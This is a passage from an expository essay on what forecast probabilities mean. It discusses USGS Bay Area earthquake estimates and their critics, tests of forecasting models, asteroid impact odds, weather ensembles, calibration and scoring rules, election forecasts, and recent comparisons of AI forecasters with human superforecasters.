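2. Estimate sizes. It calculated a magnitude for each possible break from its area, using formulas fitted to past earthquakes.
3. Estimate rates. The two sides of the southern Hayward Fault move past each other by about 9 mm a year on average, and the fault jumped about 1.9 metres in 1868. A jump of that size takes about 210 years to build up. After allowing for slow creep and for breaks of different sizes, the group put the average gap between large earthquakes there at 236 years.
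4. Check the total. A computer assembled many versions of the whole region, drawing the uncertain quantities at random. The group discarded about 40% of them because the faults' combined movement conflicted with the measured motion of the Earth's plates, and kept 2,000.
5. Choose a model of timing. The group calculated the 30-year probability in several ways, and 15 experts weighted the results.

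| Assumption about timing | Probability for the region |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes strike at random at a constant rate | 0.60 |
| Stress has to build up again after each earthquake | 0.73 |
| As above, but large earthquakes also change the stress on other faults | 0.68 |
| Experts' weighted average | 0.70 |

The experts also used a fourth method, which relies on how far a fault moved in its last earthquake. They had this information only for the San Andreas and southern Hayward faults. For the San Andreas, the method gave a probability of 0.30, while the other three gave between 0.14 and 0.18.

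The ± 0.1 is one standard deviation and reflects uncertainty about both the measurements and the models. A person who divides their confidence among models whose answers average 0.70 should have a credence of 0.70, by the same averaging that gave Lewis's 62%. The ± 0.1 indicates how far that credence might move if they learned which model was best, so it is closer to what Keynes called weight than to a second probability.

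### Whether any reading fits

In *What is the Chance of an Earthquake?* (2009), Stark and the statistician David Freedman argue that the standard interpretations of probability can't be applied to the USGS figure. They say the figure rests on a complicated mixture of geological maps, rules of thumb, expert opinion, physical models and simulations, and they call both the 0.7 and the 0.1 shaky.

Stark later considered each interpretation in turn. Faults lack the symmetry of dice, and nobody can repeat the same decades to count how many include an earthquake. Stark objects that calling the figure a degree of belief changes the subject from physics to psychology, and he sees no reason why one person's belief should matter to anyone else. According to *What is the chance of an earthquake* (2018), a post on the statistics blog Minimally Sufficient, Stark and Freedman favoured another interpretation,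 in which a probability is a property of a model that may or may not correspond to the world.

On that interpretation, "the probability is 0.7" is true if the model gives 0.7, and anyone with the group's data and computer program could check it. But people in San Francisco want to know about the faults beneath them, and the claim gives them no information about those faults unless someone shows that the model resembles them.

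Stark and Freedman are right that the 0.7 comes from neither symmetry nor repetition. They are less convincing when they rule out every standard reading, because the figure can be an evidential probability. The group was trying to work out how strongly all the measurements supported an earthquake. The experts' weights are the weak point, because other experts could have chosen different ones from the same measurements. But the three methods that cover the whole region give answers between 0.60 and 0.73, so reweighting those three could not have changed the result much. An error in something they share, such as the slip rates, could have changed it more.

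### What a simulation can add

Monte Carlo simulation is a way of doing a difficult calculation, and it can't reveal that anything in nature is random. A computer draws random values for the uncertain inputs and runs a model many times, so the spread of the results follows from the spread of the inputs. Stark makes this point with a favorite saying of Freedman's, that nobody can pull a rabbit from a hat unless someone has put one in. Stark also compares seismologists' treatment of earthquakes to dealing cards from a deck. They argue about how many high cards the deck holds and how well it has been shuffled, but nothing in physics shows that earthquakes happen this way.

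The charge is fair as far as randomness goes. The USGS group assumed, rather than discovered, that earthquakes strike at random at a constant rate and that stress builds up with random disturbances. It then calculated what followed from those assumptions.

But a simulation can also conflict with observation, as it did for the 40% of regional models that the group threw out. The remaining models passed another check. In the historical record, earthquakes above a given magnitude are about 7.9 times as common as those above the next whole magnitude. The simulated ratio was about 8.1, although the group had not adjusted its model to produce this. The group acknowledged that the match might be partly luck. The two checks support the model's long-run rates but provide little evidence about timing, and the 30-year figure depends on both.

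Stark also argues that hazard maps have failed in practice, because three recent destructive earthquakes struck places the maps had shown as relatively safe. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the world has many low-risk places, and some of them should have earthquakes even if every map is right.

### Later official estimates

Earlier working groups put the 30-year probability at 0.5 or more in 1988, for earthquakes of about magnitude 7, and at 0.67 in 1990. The first estimate after 1999 was lower and appeared in USGS's *Earthquake Probabilities in the San Francisco Bay Region: 2002–2031*. The broadcaster KQED reports a similar figure from 2007. *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (Aagaard, Blair and colleagues, 2016) gives a higher one. The website The Inertia reports that the USGS has since updated that estimate at the request of the San Francisco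 Chronicle.

| Estimate | Probability of magnitude 6.7 or more |
|---|---|
| 1999, for 2000–2030 | 70% |
| Next report, for 2002–2031 | 62% |
| 2007 | 63% |
| For 2014–2043 | 72% |
| Update for the Chronicle, for the next three decades | 74.1% |

Every later figure is within 0.1 of the original. This is less reassuring than agreement between independent studies, because the estimates share many of the same faults and measurements. A steady total can also hide large changes in its parts. Between 1990 and 1999 the total rose only from 0.67 to 0.70, but the figure for the northern Hayward Fault fell from 0.28 to 0.16, and the 1999 group added five faults that earlier groups had left out. In *Long‐term time‐dependent probabilities for the third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)*, Field, Biasi and colleagues (2015) call their model approximate and warn that the probability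 of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake may be a poor guide to other measures of hazard or loss.

The probability most recently rose, from 72% to 74.1%, because the region had gone several more years without a major earthquake. Whether quiet years should raise the probability depends on the model. If stress is building up, each quiet year makes an earthquake more likely. If earthquakes strike at a known constant rate, quiet years make no difference. Someone who estimated the rate using Laplace's rule would lower the probability after each quiet year, as with nuclear weapons.

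### Testing a model against exchangeable events

Scientists can test a model on a group of events, even though nobody can repeat a period such as 2000 to 2030. Marzocchi and Jordan (2014), in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems*, propose that scientists first specify a set of events, some observed and some still to come, that they judge exchangeable given certain known facts. Such events have a well-defined frequency, and the model implies what that frequency should be. The scientists then calculate how probable the actual data would be if the model and its stated uncertainties were correct. If that probability is very low, the model contains what Marzocchi and Jordan call an ontological error, meaning it misrepresents the system or how uncertain we are about it.

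Suppose experts think strong shaking will occur at a site in either 5% or 15% of years, give each rate a weight of one half, and treat the years as exchangeable. They expect five years with strong shaking over the next 50, but there are 11.

The experts consider rates of 5% and 15% equally likely. The probability of 11 or more such years is almost zero if the rate is 5% and about 12% if it is 15%, so on the experts' view it is about 6%. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the test does not reject the model. It would have rejected the model if there had been 15 such years, because the experts' view gives 15 or more a probability of only about 0.3%. A careless tester might use the average rate of 10%, which the experts never claimed, and wrongly reject the model because the probability of 11 or more such years would then be only 0.9%.

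A forecaster's "plus or minus" affects the result of the test, because a model with wider uncertainty is compatible with more outcomes. The test also answers part of Stark and Freedman's complaint, since a probability for one place and period can be tested as one of a set. People still have to choose the set, as they have to choose a reference class. Marzocchi and Jordan want them to choose it outside the model, so that the model doesn't determine how it is tested.

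Marzocchi and Montanari (2026), in *Uncertainties in natural systems may be uncomfortable*, extend the approach to other natural hazards and call for a common hierarchy of uncertainties. They think a forecast has to include all its uncertainties before anyone can evaluate it properly. Two referees challenged the draft's argument that testing a model against data becomes meaningless if probabilities are subjective. Francesca Pianosi, who regards probabilities as the consensus of well-informed people, replied that such people rely on tests to reach that consensus.

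Pianosi's objection is a good one. The experts in the example could treat their two rates as credences, and 15 years of strong shaking could still count against those rates. But a subjectivist can't say that the test has compared the model with a true chance.

The other referee, who was anonymous, objected to the claim that randomness belongs to a model and not directly to the natural process. The referee wrote that when a volcano erupts, the amount of ash and the direction of the wind are random, and scientists cannot change that. But scientists can choose which eruptions to ask about, and the direction of the ash is much less uncertain for an eruption tomorrow, when they have a wind forecast, than for one on an unknown date. Marzocchi and Montanari can therefore say that the amount of randomness depends on how one defines the set of events, without denying that the wind varies.

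### Next-day forecasts in California

The largest recent test of this kind is *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (2026), by Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, including Marzocchi. Between August 2007 and August 2018, 27 models produced 51,625 forecasts for California, each issued at midnight for the next 24 hours. 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more occurred in that time. The forecasts ran automatically, so nobody could adjust them after seeing the results.

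Many of the models rely on the fact that earthquakes come in clusters. Each earthquake raises the expected number of further earthquakes nearby, and the increase fades over the following days and weeks. Bayona and colleagues focused on the 21 models that covered all earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more.

| What the researchers tested | Models that passed, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Total number, assuming a Poisson distribution | 2 |
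| Total number, allowing for more variation | 20 |
| Locations | 15 |
| Magnitudes | 20 |

The results for the total number of earthquakes depend heavily on whether earthquakes are assumed to be independent. In a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events, the variance equals the average. One model forecast about 678 earthquakes over 11 years, so its standard deviation would be √678, or 26, and a 95% range would run from about 627 to 729. There were 579, so the model failed the test. But earthquakes trigger other earthquakes, and a few large clusters can make the total vary much more than it would if they were independent. Bayona and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a wider distribution, whose variance they estimated from the historical record.

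The wider distribution is more realistic, but it also makes the test easier to pass. One model passed despite overestimating the long-term number by about 44%. The better models were much more accurate. One forecast 254 earthquakes over about eight years, and 246 occurred. The models that failed on location tended to spread the risk over too wide an area or concentrate it in too few places.

Every available model underestimated the number of earthquakes on the days when four major sequences began, including the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of April 2010. The underestimates continued for two days after that earthquake. Bayona and colleagues regard this as a major limitation, because the models usually give a large earthquake a low probability until smaller ones have begun. This matters to anyone hoping for a warning, but the underestimates are weak evidence against the probabilities,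 because the researchers picked those days for their large earthquakes. A forecaster who gave each day the right small probability would also appear to have forecast too low on the days when a large earthquake happened.

The models were also generally more informative than a map with constant rates. During the 20 months that included the 2010 earthquakes, the two best models gave the small areas where earthquakes struck probabilities about 350 times as high, on average, as the map did. From July to October 2012, no model clearly beat the map. Stark points out that a simple rule also works quite well, which is to predict another earthquake nearby within days of any sizeable one. Bayona and colleagues didn't compare the models with such a rule, so their results don't show how much the models' probabilities add to what the rule provides.

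These results support next-day forecasts much more than the 30-year figure for the Bay Area. The researchers could check next-day forecasts against thousands of days and hundreds of earthquakes. Only two of the earthquakes in the main sequences reached magnitude 6.7, and neither was in the Bay Area. The two kinds of forecast also depend on different mechanisms, so a next-day model can predict aftershocks well even if its developers know nothing about how stress builds up on a fault over centuries.

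The Bay Area's record provides little evidence so far about the 30-year figure. By the end of 2024, 25 years had passed without an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more. If the rate were constant, a quiet period that long would have a probability of 37% if the 30-year probability were 70%, and 67% if it were 38%. The quiet years therefore favour the lower figure by less than two to one.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

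In late December 2024, astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide that might hit the Earth in December 2032. NASA's estimate of the probability of an impact passed 1% in January 2025, peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell below 0.01% within a week.

Unlike the behaviour of faults, the motion of an asteroid follows laws that physicists know extremely well. Gravity had almost entirely determined whether 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth, so the chance of an impact was close to 0 or 1 throughout. The 3% reflected how uncertain astronomers still were about the orbit. They had followed the asteroid for only a few weeks, and even an error of one centimetre a second in its speed adds up to about 2,500 km over eight years.

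To calculate the probability, astronomers find the orbits that fit the observations, weight each one by how well it fits, and work out what share of the total weight belongs to orbits that hit the Earth. The diagram below shows why that share can rise before it falls. In it, the places where the asteroid might cross the Earth's path form a row of 99 positions, each as wide as the Earth and all equally probable. The Earth will be at position 60.

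| Stage | Positions still possible | Where the Earth is | Probability of impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| First observations | 1 to 99 | Inside the range | 1/99, or 1% |
| More observations | 34 to 66 | Inside the range | 1/33, or 3% |
| Still more | 34 to 44 | Outside the range | 0 |

As the range shrinks, the Earth takes up a growing share of it until the range no longer includes the Earth. The real range has no sharp edges, so the published figure fell to a tiny value and not straight to zero.

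People should not expect a rise like this to continue. When the probability is 1%, there is a one-third chance that the range will still include the Earth after the next observations, which would raise the probability to 3%, and a two-thirds chance that it will exclude the Earth, which would lower the probability to zero. The weighted average of these results is still 1%. At 3%, there is likewise a one-third chance of a rise to 9% and a two-thirds chance of a fall to zero.

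The 3% was a good measure of what the evidence supported in mid-February, even though the asteroid is expected to miss. Astronomers had strong grounds for it because they had tested the law of gravity and the accuracy of their telescopes on many other objects. The Bay Area group, however, had to choose between rival models of how earthquakes happen, no matter how carefully it measured the faults.

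### How a weather ensemble becomes a probability

Weather forecasters face a similar problem to astronomers, but small errors in their starting measurements grow within days. Recht (2026), in *Cool's Moving Out and Moving In*, explains how forecasters get a chance of rain from deterministic equations. They combine readings from weather stations and other instruments to estimate the present state of the atmosphere. Because the readings are incomplete and slightly inaccurate, the estimate is a probability distribution over possible states. Forecasters draw a few dozen states from this distribution and run the equations forward from each to produce an ensemble of forecasts. If it rains in 40 of 50 runs, the raw chance of rain is 80%.

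With only 50 runs, random sampling gives that figure a standard error of nearly six percentage points. Running the model 5,000 times would cut this to about half a point, but the extra runs would only make the forecaster more certain of what the model implies. The 80% is a good probability of rain only if the starting states fairly represent forecasters' uncertainty about the current state of the atmosphere and the model correctly predicts the weather that follows from each one.

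Recht doubts that the share of model runs with a given outcome is a valid probability, because the model's assumptions introduce biases. Weather agencies therefore adjust their figures using past results. If it rained on 70% of past days when 80% of the runs had rain, an agency could announce 70%. The published number is then based partly on physics and partly on counts of past cases.

### Structural model error

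A model has structural model error if its equations differ from the way the real system works, so that no choice of parameter values would make it correct. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that even a tiny error of this kind can ruin a probability forecast.

Their example is a pond of fish that breed every week. The number r is the fish population as a share of the most that the pond can hold. An apprentice forecaster thinks that next week's share will be

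4r(1 − r).

The true rule is slightly different:

0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³).

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in a single week. For instance, if the pond is 85.3% full, the apprentice predicts 50.0% for the next week and the true figure is 49.5%.

The apprentice doesn't know exactly how many fish there are, so he runs his rule from 1,024 starting points close to the truth, as a weather forecaster would. Frigg and colleagues ran the true rule from the same points. The two sets of results overlapped well after two and four weeks, but not at all after eight. By then the apprentice gave high probabilities to populations that were impossible under the true rule from those starting points, and almost no probability to the populations that would actually occur.

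This happens because errors under the apprentice's rule roughly double each week, on average. An error of 0.005 reaches 0.64 after seven doublings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The spread of the starting points grows too, but if it begins much smaller than the error in the rule, all 1,024 runs can move away from the truth together and agree on a wrong result.

Chaos in a perfect model is less of a problem. Someone who knew the true rule but not the exact number of fish could still give good probabilities for the eighth week, though not a single figure. Frigg and colleagues call the damage done by a small error in a model's structure the hawkmoth effect, after the butterfly effect, in which a tiny change in the starting state leads to a very different outcome. They believe forecasters have no general remedy for it. The anonymous referee of Marzocchi and Montanari's draft complained that it left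 out this kind of uncertainty, which is perhaps the hardest to quantify.

Frigg and colleagues anticipated the objection that the fish are a special case, and offer a general mathematical argument that other nonlinear models have the same weakness. But an argument that small errors can ruin a forecast doesn't show that they have ruined a particular one. The apprentice's own forecasts were still good after four weeks. Three-day weather forecasts are now very accurate, and Recht reports that forecasters gained about a day of accuracy every ten years between 1985 and 2020. Weather models must contain structural errors, but these do limited damage to three-day forecasts.

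Forecasters can also combine several models, as the El Niño forecasters did. This helps if the models have different errors. If they all leave out the same process, they may agree closely and still be wrong, as the apprentice's 1,024 runs were.

The most practical reply is to use outcomes to find and correct the errors. An imperfect model can pass Marzocchi and Jordan's test if it is reliable enough for its purpose. An agency that forecasts rain gets a new result every day, so it can learn how much to trust a forecast in which 40 of 50 runs show rain, even if it doesn't know which equation is wrong. This works only while the errors stay roughly the same. A climate scientist who runs 50 simulations of rainfall in 2080 can check the model against past rainfall, but a process that matters only in a warmer world could make all 50 runs wrong without showing up in that check.

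## Support from a forecaster's record: calibration and scores

A weather agency relies on a track record when it checks how often it rained after 40 of 50 model runs showed rain. A track record can support a forecast even when nobody knows how the forecaster arrived at it, so people also use track records to judge pundits, betting markets and AI systems.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain, on 20% of the days she gives a 20% chance, and so on. Dawid's definition, which Foster and Vohra (2011) quote in *Calibration*, assumes an infinite series of forecasts. Over a finite series, even exactly correct probabilities will match the observed frequencies only roughly.

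The Brier score, which penalised incoherent forecasts in an earlier example, also measures accuracy. For yes-or-no questions, many people count only the gap for the event itself, which halves the penalty. The penalty for a 70% forecast is then 0.3² = 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster's score is the average penalty, so lower is better.

Suppose Ana makes ten forecasts of rain:

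| Ana's forecast | Days | Days with rain | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.80 |
| 30% | 5 | 1 | 1 × 0.49 + 4 × 0.09 = 0.85 |

Her Brier score is 1.65/10 = 0.165. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + r(1 − r),

where r is the overall rate of rain.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often it rained when she stated it. The 80% forecasts match exactly and the 30% forecasts are off by 0.1, so the average is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Resolution measures how well she separates wet days from dry ones. It rained on half the days overall, but on 80% of the days when she forecast 80% and 20% of the days when she forecast 30%. Each rate is 0.3 from the overall rate, so her resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. The last term, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, is the same for everyone who forecasts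 these ten days. The total is 0.005 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.165.

Ben knows only that it rains on half of all days, so he says 50% every time. His calibration error is zero, lower than Ana's, but his resolution is also zero, and his Brier score is 0.25. Nobody can use his forecasts to decide when to take an umbrella. Foster and Hart (2023) give a more extreme example, in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones, and another always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

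A forecaster can also hide information on purpose and stay calibrated. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) analyses an expert who knows the true probabilities but has a stake in her client's decision. Suppose a broker knows that a share has a 90% chance of rising on half of all days and a 30% chance on the rest, and her client buys whenever she says more than 50%. If she says 60% every day, she will pass any simple calibration test, and the client will also buy on the days when the chance is only 30%.

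The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state their actual credence. Someone with a credence of q who forecasts p expects a penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q. Other proper rules can rank forecasters differently. Suppose it rains on half of all days and two forecasters are both calibrated. One always says 85% or 15%. The other correctly forecasts rain or no rain with certainty on 40% of days and says 50% on the rest. The first has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.128 against 0.150. The second has the better logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, at 0.416 against 0.423.

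In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove that a forecaster who is calibrated in the long run by the Brier measure is also calibrated by every other proper rule with bounded penalties. However, which of two forecasters is more informative can depend on the rule. Every decision that depends on a forecast generates its own proper score, so the better forecaster for a farmer could be worse for an airline.

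### How many forecasts a test needs

Ana gave a 30% chance of rain on five days, and it rained on one of them. If the chance had been exactly 30% each day, independently of the other days, there would still have been a 53% chance of at most one wet day. Her calibration error is therefore no evidence that she is badly calibrated.

Suppose Carl has made many forecasts of 70%, and such events actually occur 60% of the time. A tester wants at most a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting a calibrated forecaster, and an 80% chance of catching Carl. The number of independent forecasts needed is about

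n = [(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))/(0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 170.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Over 170 forecasts, a calibrated forecaster would average 119 events and Carl would average 102. The test rejects calibration if the count is below about 108. If Carl's events occurred 65% of the time, the tester would need about 680 forecasts, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. With only 170, he would pass about 70% of the time, so passing is weak evidence of perfect calibration.

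A large error is much easier to find. If someone gives each of ten independent events a 65% chance and only one occurs, the probability of one or fewer occurring under those forecasts is about 1 in 1,850.

### Presidential elections

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated that a forecaster would need 170 presidential elections, or 680 years, to have a 95% chance of calling more winners correctly than a pundit who tosses a coin.

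| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had called three of the previous four elections correctly, or 75%. Distinguishing a forecaster with 89% accuracy from one with 85% would take 2,588 years.

The pundit's luck adds noise to this comparison, but a method without a pundit gives almost the same answer. A calibrated forecaster who always gives the favourite 75% needs about 23 elections, on average, before the outcomes are 20 times as probable under those forecasts as under forecasts of 50%.

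State results provide less evidence than the same number of independent results would, because one polling error can affect many states at once. According to a formula from Grimmer and colleagues, results from 50 states contain about as much information as 4.6 independent results if the correlation between a forecaster's errors in any two states is 0.2. Even an unlimited number of counties with that correlation would contain no more information than five independent results. The researchers also ran a simulation with realistic correlations, treating FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth. They needed 21 elections, or 84 years, to distinguish it from The Economist's model by their Brier scores on states.

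The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked on The Economist's forecast, replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) that the calculation throws away information by recording only who won. Suppose one model expects a candidate to get 54% of the vote, with a standard deviation of two points, and another expects 50% with the same standard deviation. If the candidate gets 54%, the result favours the first model by 7.4 to one. Recording only the win gives a ratio of less than two to one, because the first model gave the candidate a 98% chance of winning and the second gave 50%.

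Gelman also pointed out that nobody would have tossed a coin to predict landslides such as the 1984 election. Elliott Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, made a similar point about safe states such as Wyoming, and suggested that a fairer comparison would be with a pundit who expects each state to vote as it did last time. The economist Rajiv Sethi recommends giving each model an imaginary budget to bet with in prediction markets, and expects a coin-tosser would lose heavily.

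Grimmer and colleagues answered that it would still take 48 years to distinguish a model with 85% accuracy from a coin flip, and longer to distinguish it from a pundit who recognises obvious winners. Gelman is right that vote margins are much more informative than winners, but they are less helpful for checking a 95% probability of victory, which depends on how often polls are very wrong. A model can predict ordinary margins well and still misjudge how often large polling errors occur.

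Both sides agree that election results can't show which of several reasonable models is best. From 2008 to 2020, forecasts based on polls missed the two-party vote by an average of 0.9 points, and those based on the economy and similar factors by 1.0. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) warn in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that when calibration is so hard to check, incentives may affect how much uncertainty forecasters report.

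Results can still be strong evidence against an extreme forecast. According to *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017), FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance of winning on the morning of the election, The New York Times 91%, The Huffington Post 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%. Her defeat favours FiveThirtyEight's forecast over Princeton's by 28 to one, because FiveThirtyEight gave that outcome a 28% chance and Princeton gave it 1%.

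People also misread what a forecast predicts. In 2024 the leading models gave Donald Trump and Kamala Harris about an even chance, and Trump won all seven battleground states. Gelman defends those models in *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025). The models gave even odds on the winner but did not predict a close result. The forecaster Nate Silver had written that a normal polling error of about three points could give one candidate all seven states.

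### Passing a test without knowing anything

In 1982 Dawid proved that coherent forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run. The theorem concerns only what they expect of themselves, and they may still turn out to be poorly calibrated.

The statistician David Oakes showed in 1985 that no fixed method is calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes. An opponent who controlled the weather and knew the forecaster's method could make it rain whenever the method gave less than 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 0.5, so the calibration error would be at least 0.25. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) extends this argument to forecasters who use chance.

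Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can defeat Oakes's opponent by randomising. The opponent still knows the method but must choose the weather before seeing the forecaster's random draw. Suppose it has rained too often after forecasts of 40% and too rarely after forecasts of 50%. The forecaster picks one of these two forecasts at random. Rain would worsen the record of the 40% forecasts but improve that of the 50% forecasts. A dry day would do the reverse, so the opponent can't reliably make both records worse.

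Their 2011 survey gives a general proof from game theory that some random method of forecasting is almost calibrated whatever the weather does, and that it requires no knowledge of meteorology. The proof treats the weather as chosen by an opponent. If forecasters knew the opponent's strategy, including any probabilities in it, they could keep their calibration error small by calculating the probability of rain each day and rounding it slightly. The minimax theorem says that in a game of this kind, a player who randomises well can do equally well without knowing the opponent's strategy.

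In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and is very likely to pass someone who states the true probabilities, whatever those are. Someone who knows only the test can pass it with the same high probability. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because forecasters can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones, and a random choice among tests that meet Sandroni's conditions also meets them.

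These theorems are a serious objection to certifying a forecaster by calibration alone, but they matter less in ordinary use:

- Ignorant forecasters can guarantee low calibration error but not high resolution. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, therefore recommend judging expertise by the Brier score. They also show how to correct any forecaster's calibration without losing their expertise, for example by replacing each forecast with the rate at which events have occurred after that forecast so far.
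- A tester can compare forecasters on the same questions. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes a test in which an informed forecaster faces an uninformed one. Either the test identifies the informed one, or their forecasts are close to each other.
- Sandroni's test must pass the truth under every possible process. A tester who can rule out most processes in advance, perhaps because physics excludes them, can use a stricter test.
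- Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that rarely rejects the true probabilities and that no random strategy can beat. It has to do without a fixed deadline, because Sandroni's theorem covers tests that have one.
- The random method needs feedback. Someone who has to submit 170 forecasts before learning any of the outcomes can't correct their record along the way.

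### Human judgement and markets

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the Cold War, which made him wonder what "expert" meant (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He spent two decades collecting experts' forecasts. According to figures that Foster and Vohra quote, optimists gave rosy ten-year scenarios a 65% probability, but 15% of them came true. Pessimists gave bleak ones a 70% probability, and 12% came true.

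If every optimistic forecast had been exactly 65%, the Brier score would have been 0.25 for calibration error plus 0.15 × 0.85 for the variance of the outcomes, or about 0.38. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The scenarios weren't independent, but bad luck is unlikely to explain errors this large. Tetlock also found that "foxes", experts who drew on many perspectives, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who relied on one big idea.

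Other professionals have done much better. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found very good calibration and resolution. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Their probabilities were less extreme than was justified by their ability to distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't. This doesn't show that they were better judges than Tetlock's experts, because the two groups answered different questions, and a forecaster can get an excellent score on easy ones.

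Tournaments avoid this problem by asking everyone the same questions. Tetlock helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. Its most accurate members became known as superforecasters. In randomised trials run as part of the tournament, teams did better than individuals.

Some of the people at the top of any leaderboard are there by luck. If 1,000 people each guessed ten coin tosses, we would expect about one to get all ten right. Doing well again is a better sign of skill. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal cup of about fifty questions. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that two humans and two AI systems from the spring 2026 top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer.

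Traders in prediction markets buy and sell tickets like the £1 ones in the earlier betting examples, so a ticket's price resembles a probability. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found in 2013 that prices were reasonably well calibrated shortly before an outcome but biased for events further away, when they were too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones. One reason is that a trader who is 97% sure of an event five years away has little to gain by paying £0.97 for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens, since a savings account could earn more.

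Whether markets beat other methods is disputed. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien found that polls predict elections better than markets do, if forecasters allow for the fact that early leads tend to shrink. On ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, some questions come with a current market price. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 forecasters there against that price. A few could easily have appeared to beat it by chance in so many tests, so Dominus set a stricter standard and found none that reliably did. An AI system from the company Cassi and the median superforecaster came closest.

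Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, says in *Not So Fast* that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on US interest-rate decisions. Its example is September 2025, when they put the chance of a cut at 100% and the market put it in the low 90s. The cut happened, but that outcome favours a forecast of 100% over one of 92% by only about 1.09 to one. A long series of such decisions would be much better evidence.

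### Language-model forecasters

The latest comparison with skilled humans is Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which Metaculus published on 1 December 2026. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points.

A gap of 0.26 with that p-value implies a standard error of about three points, so the results are compatible with either the humans or the bots being about six points better. That rules out a gap as large as last year's but doesn't show that the teams are equal. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

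In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extended the comparison to later questions statistically. Good Judgment objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, unlike in their usual work. It also points out that one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given. A system can build a good record by copying accurate market prices, but its forecasts then add no information beyond those prices.

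Developers also test systems on questions whose answers are already known, but the systems may have already seen those answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses, cites a study in which models that had seen the outcomes could not forecast as though they hadn't, even when told to. Live tournaments avoid this problem. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was in first place in one such tournament, the summer Metaculus Cup, on 20 August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

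Some of these systems give reasons. When Alexander asked one from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would have half as many colds by 2040, it answered 7% and cited 212 sources. Readers can check whether those sources support 7%, so they can treat the figure as an evidential probability.

Suppose instead that a system prints only "30%", and its record is the only support for the number. The record supports the claim that the answer turns out to be yes for about 30% of the questions like this one to which the system gives 30%. This claim is factual, because its truth doesn't depend on anyone's opinion and outcomes can count against it. It differs from the claims that this event has a 30% chance and that all the available evidence supports 30%.

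Two forecasters can both be calibrated and still give different probabilities for the same event. In Foster and Hart's example, it rains every other day, and one calibrated forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain for a day to which the other gives 50%. Each figure matches how often it has rained when that forecaster gave it. But it has rained every time the two forecasters gave this pair of figures, so someone who knows both records should expect rain.

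### From a good record to one new forecast

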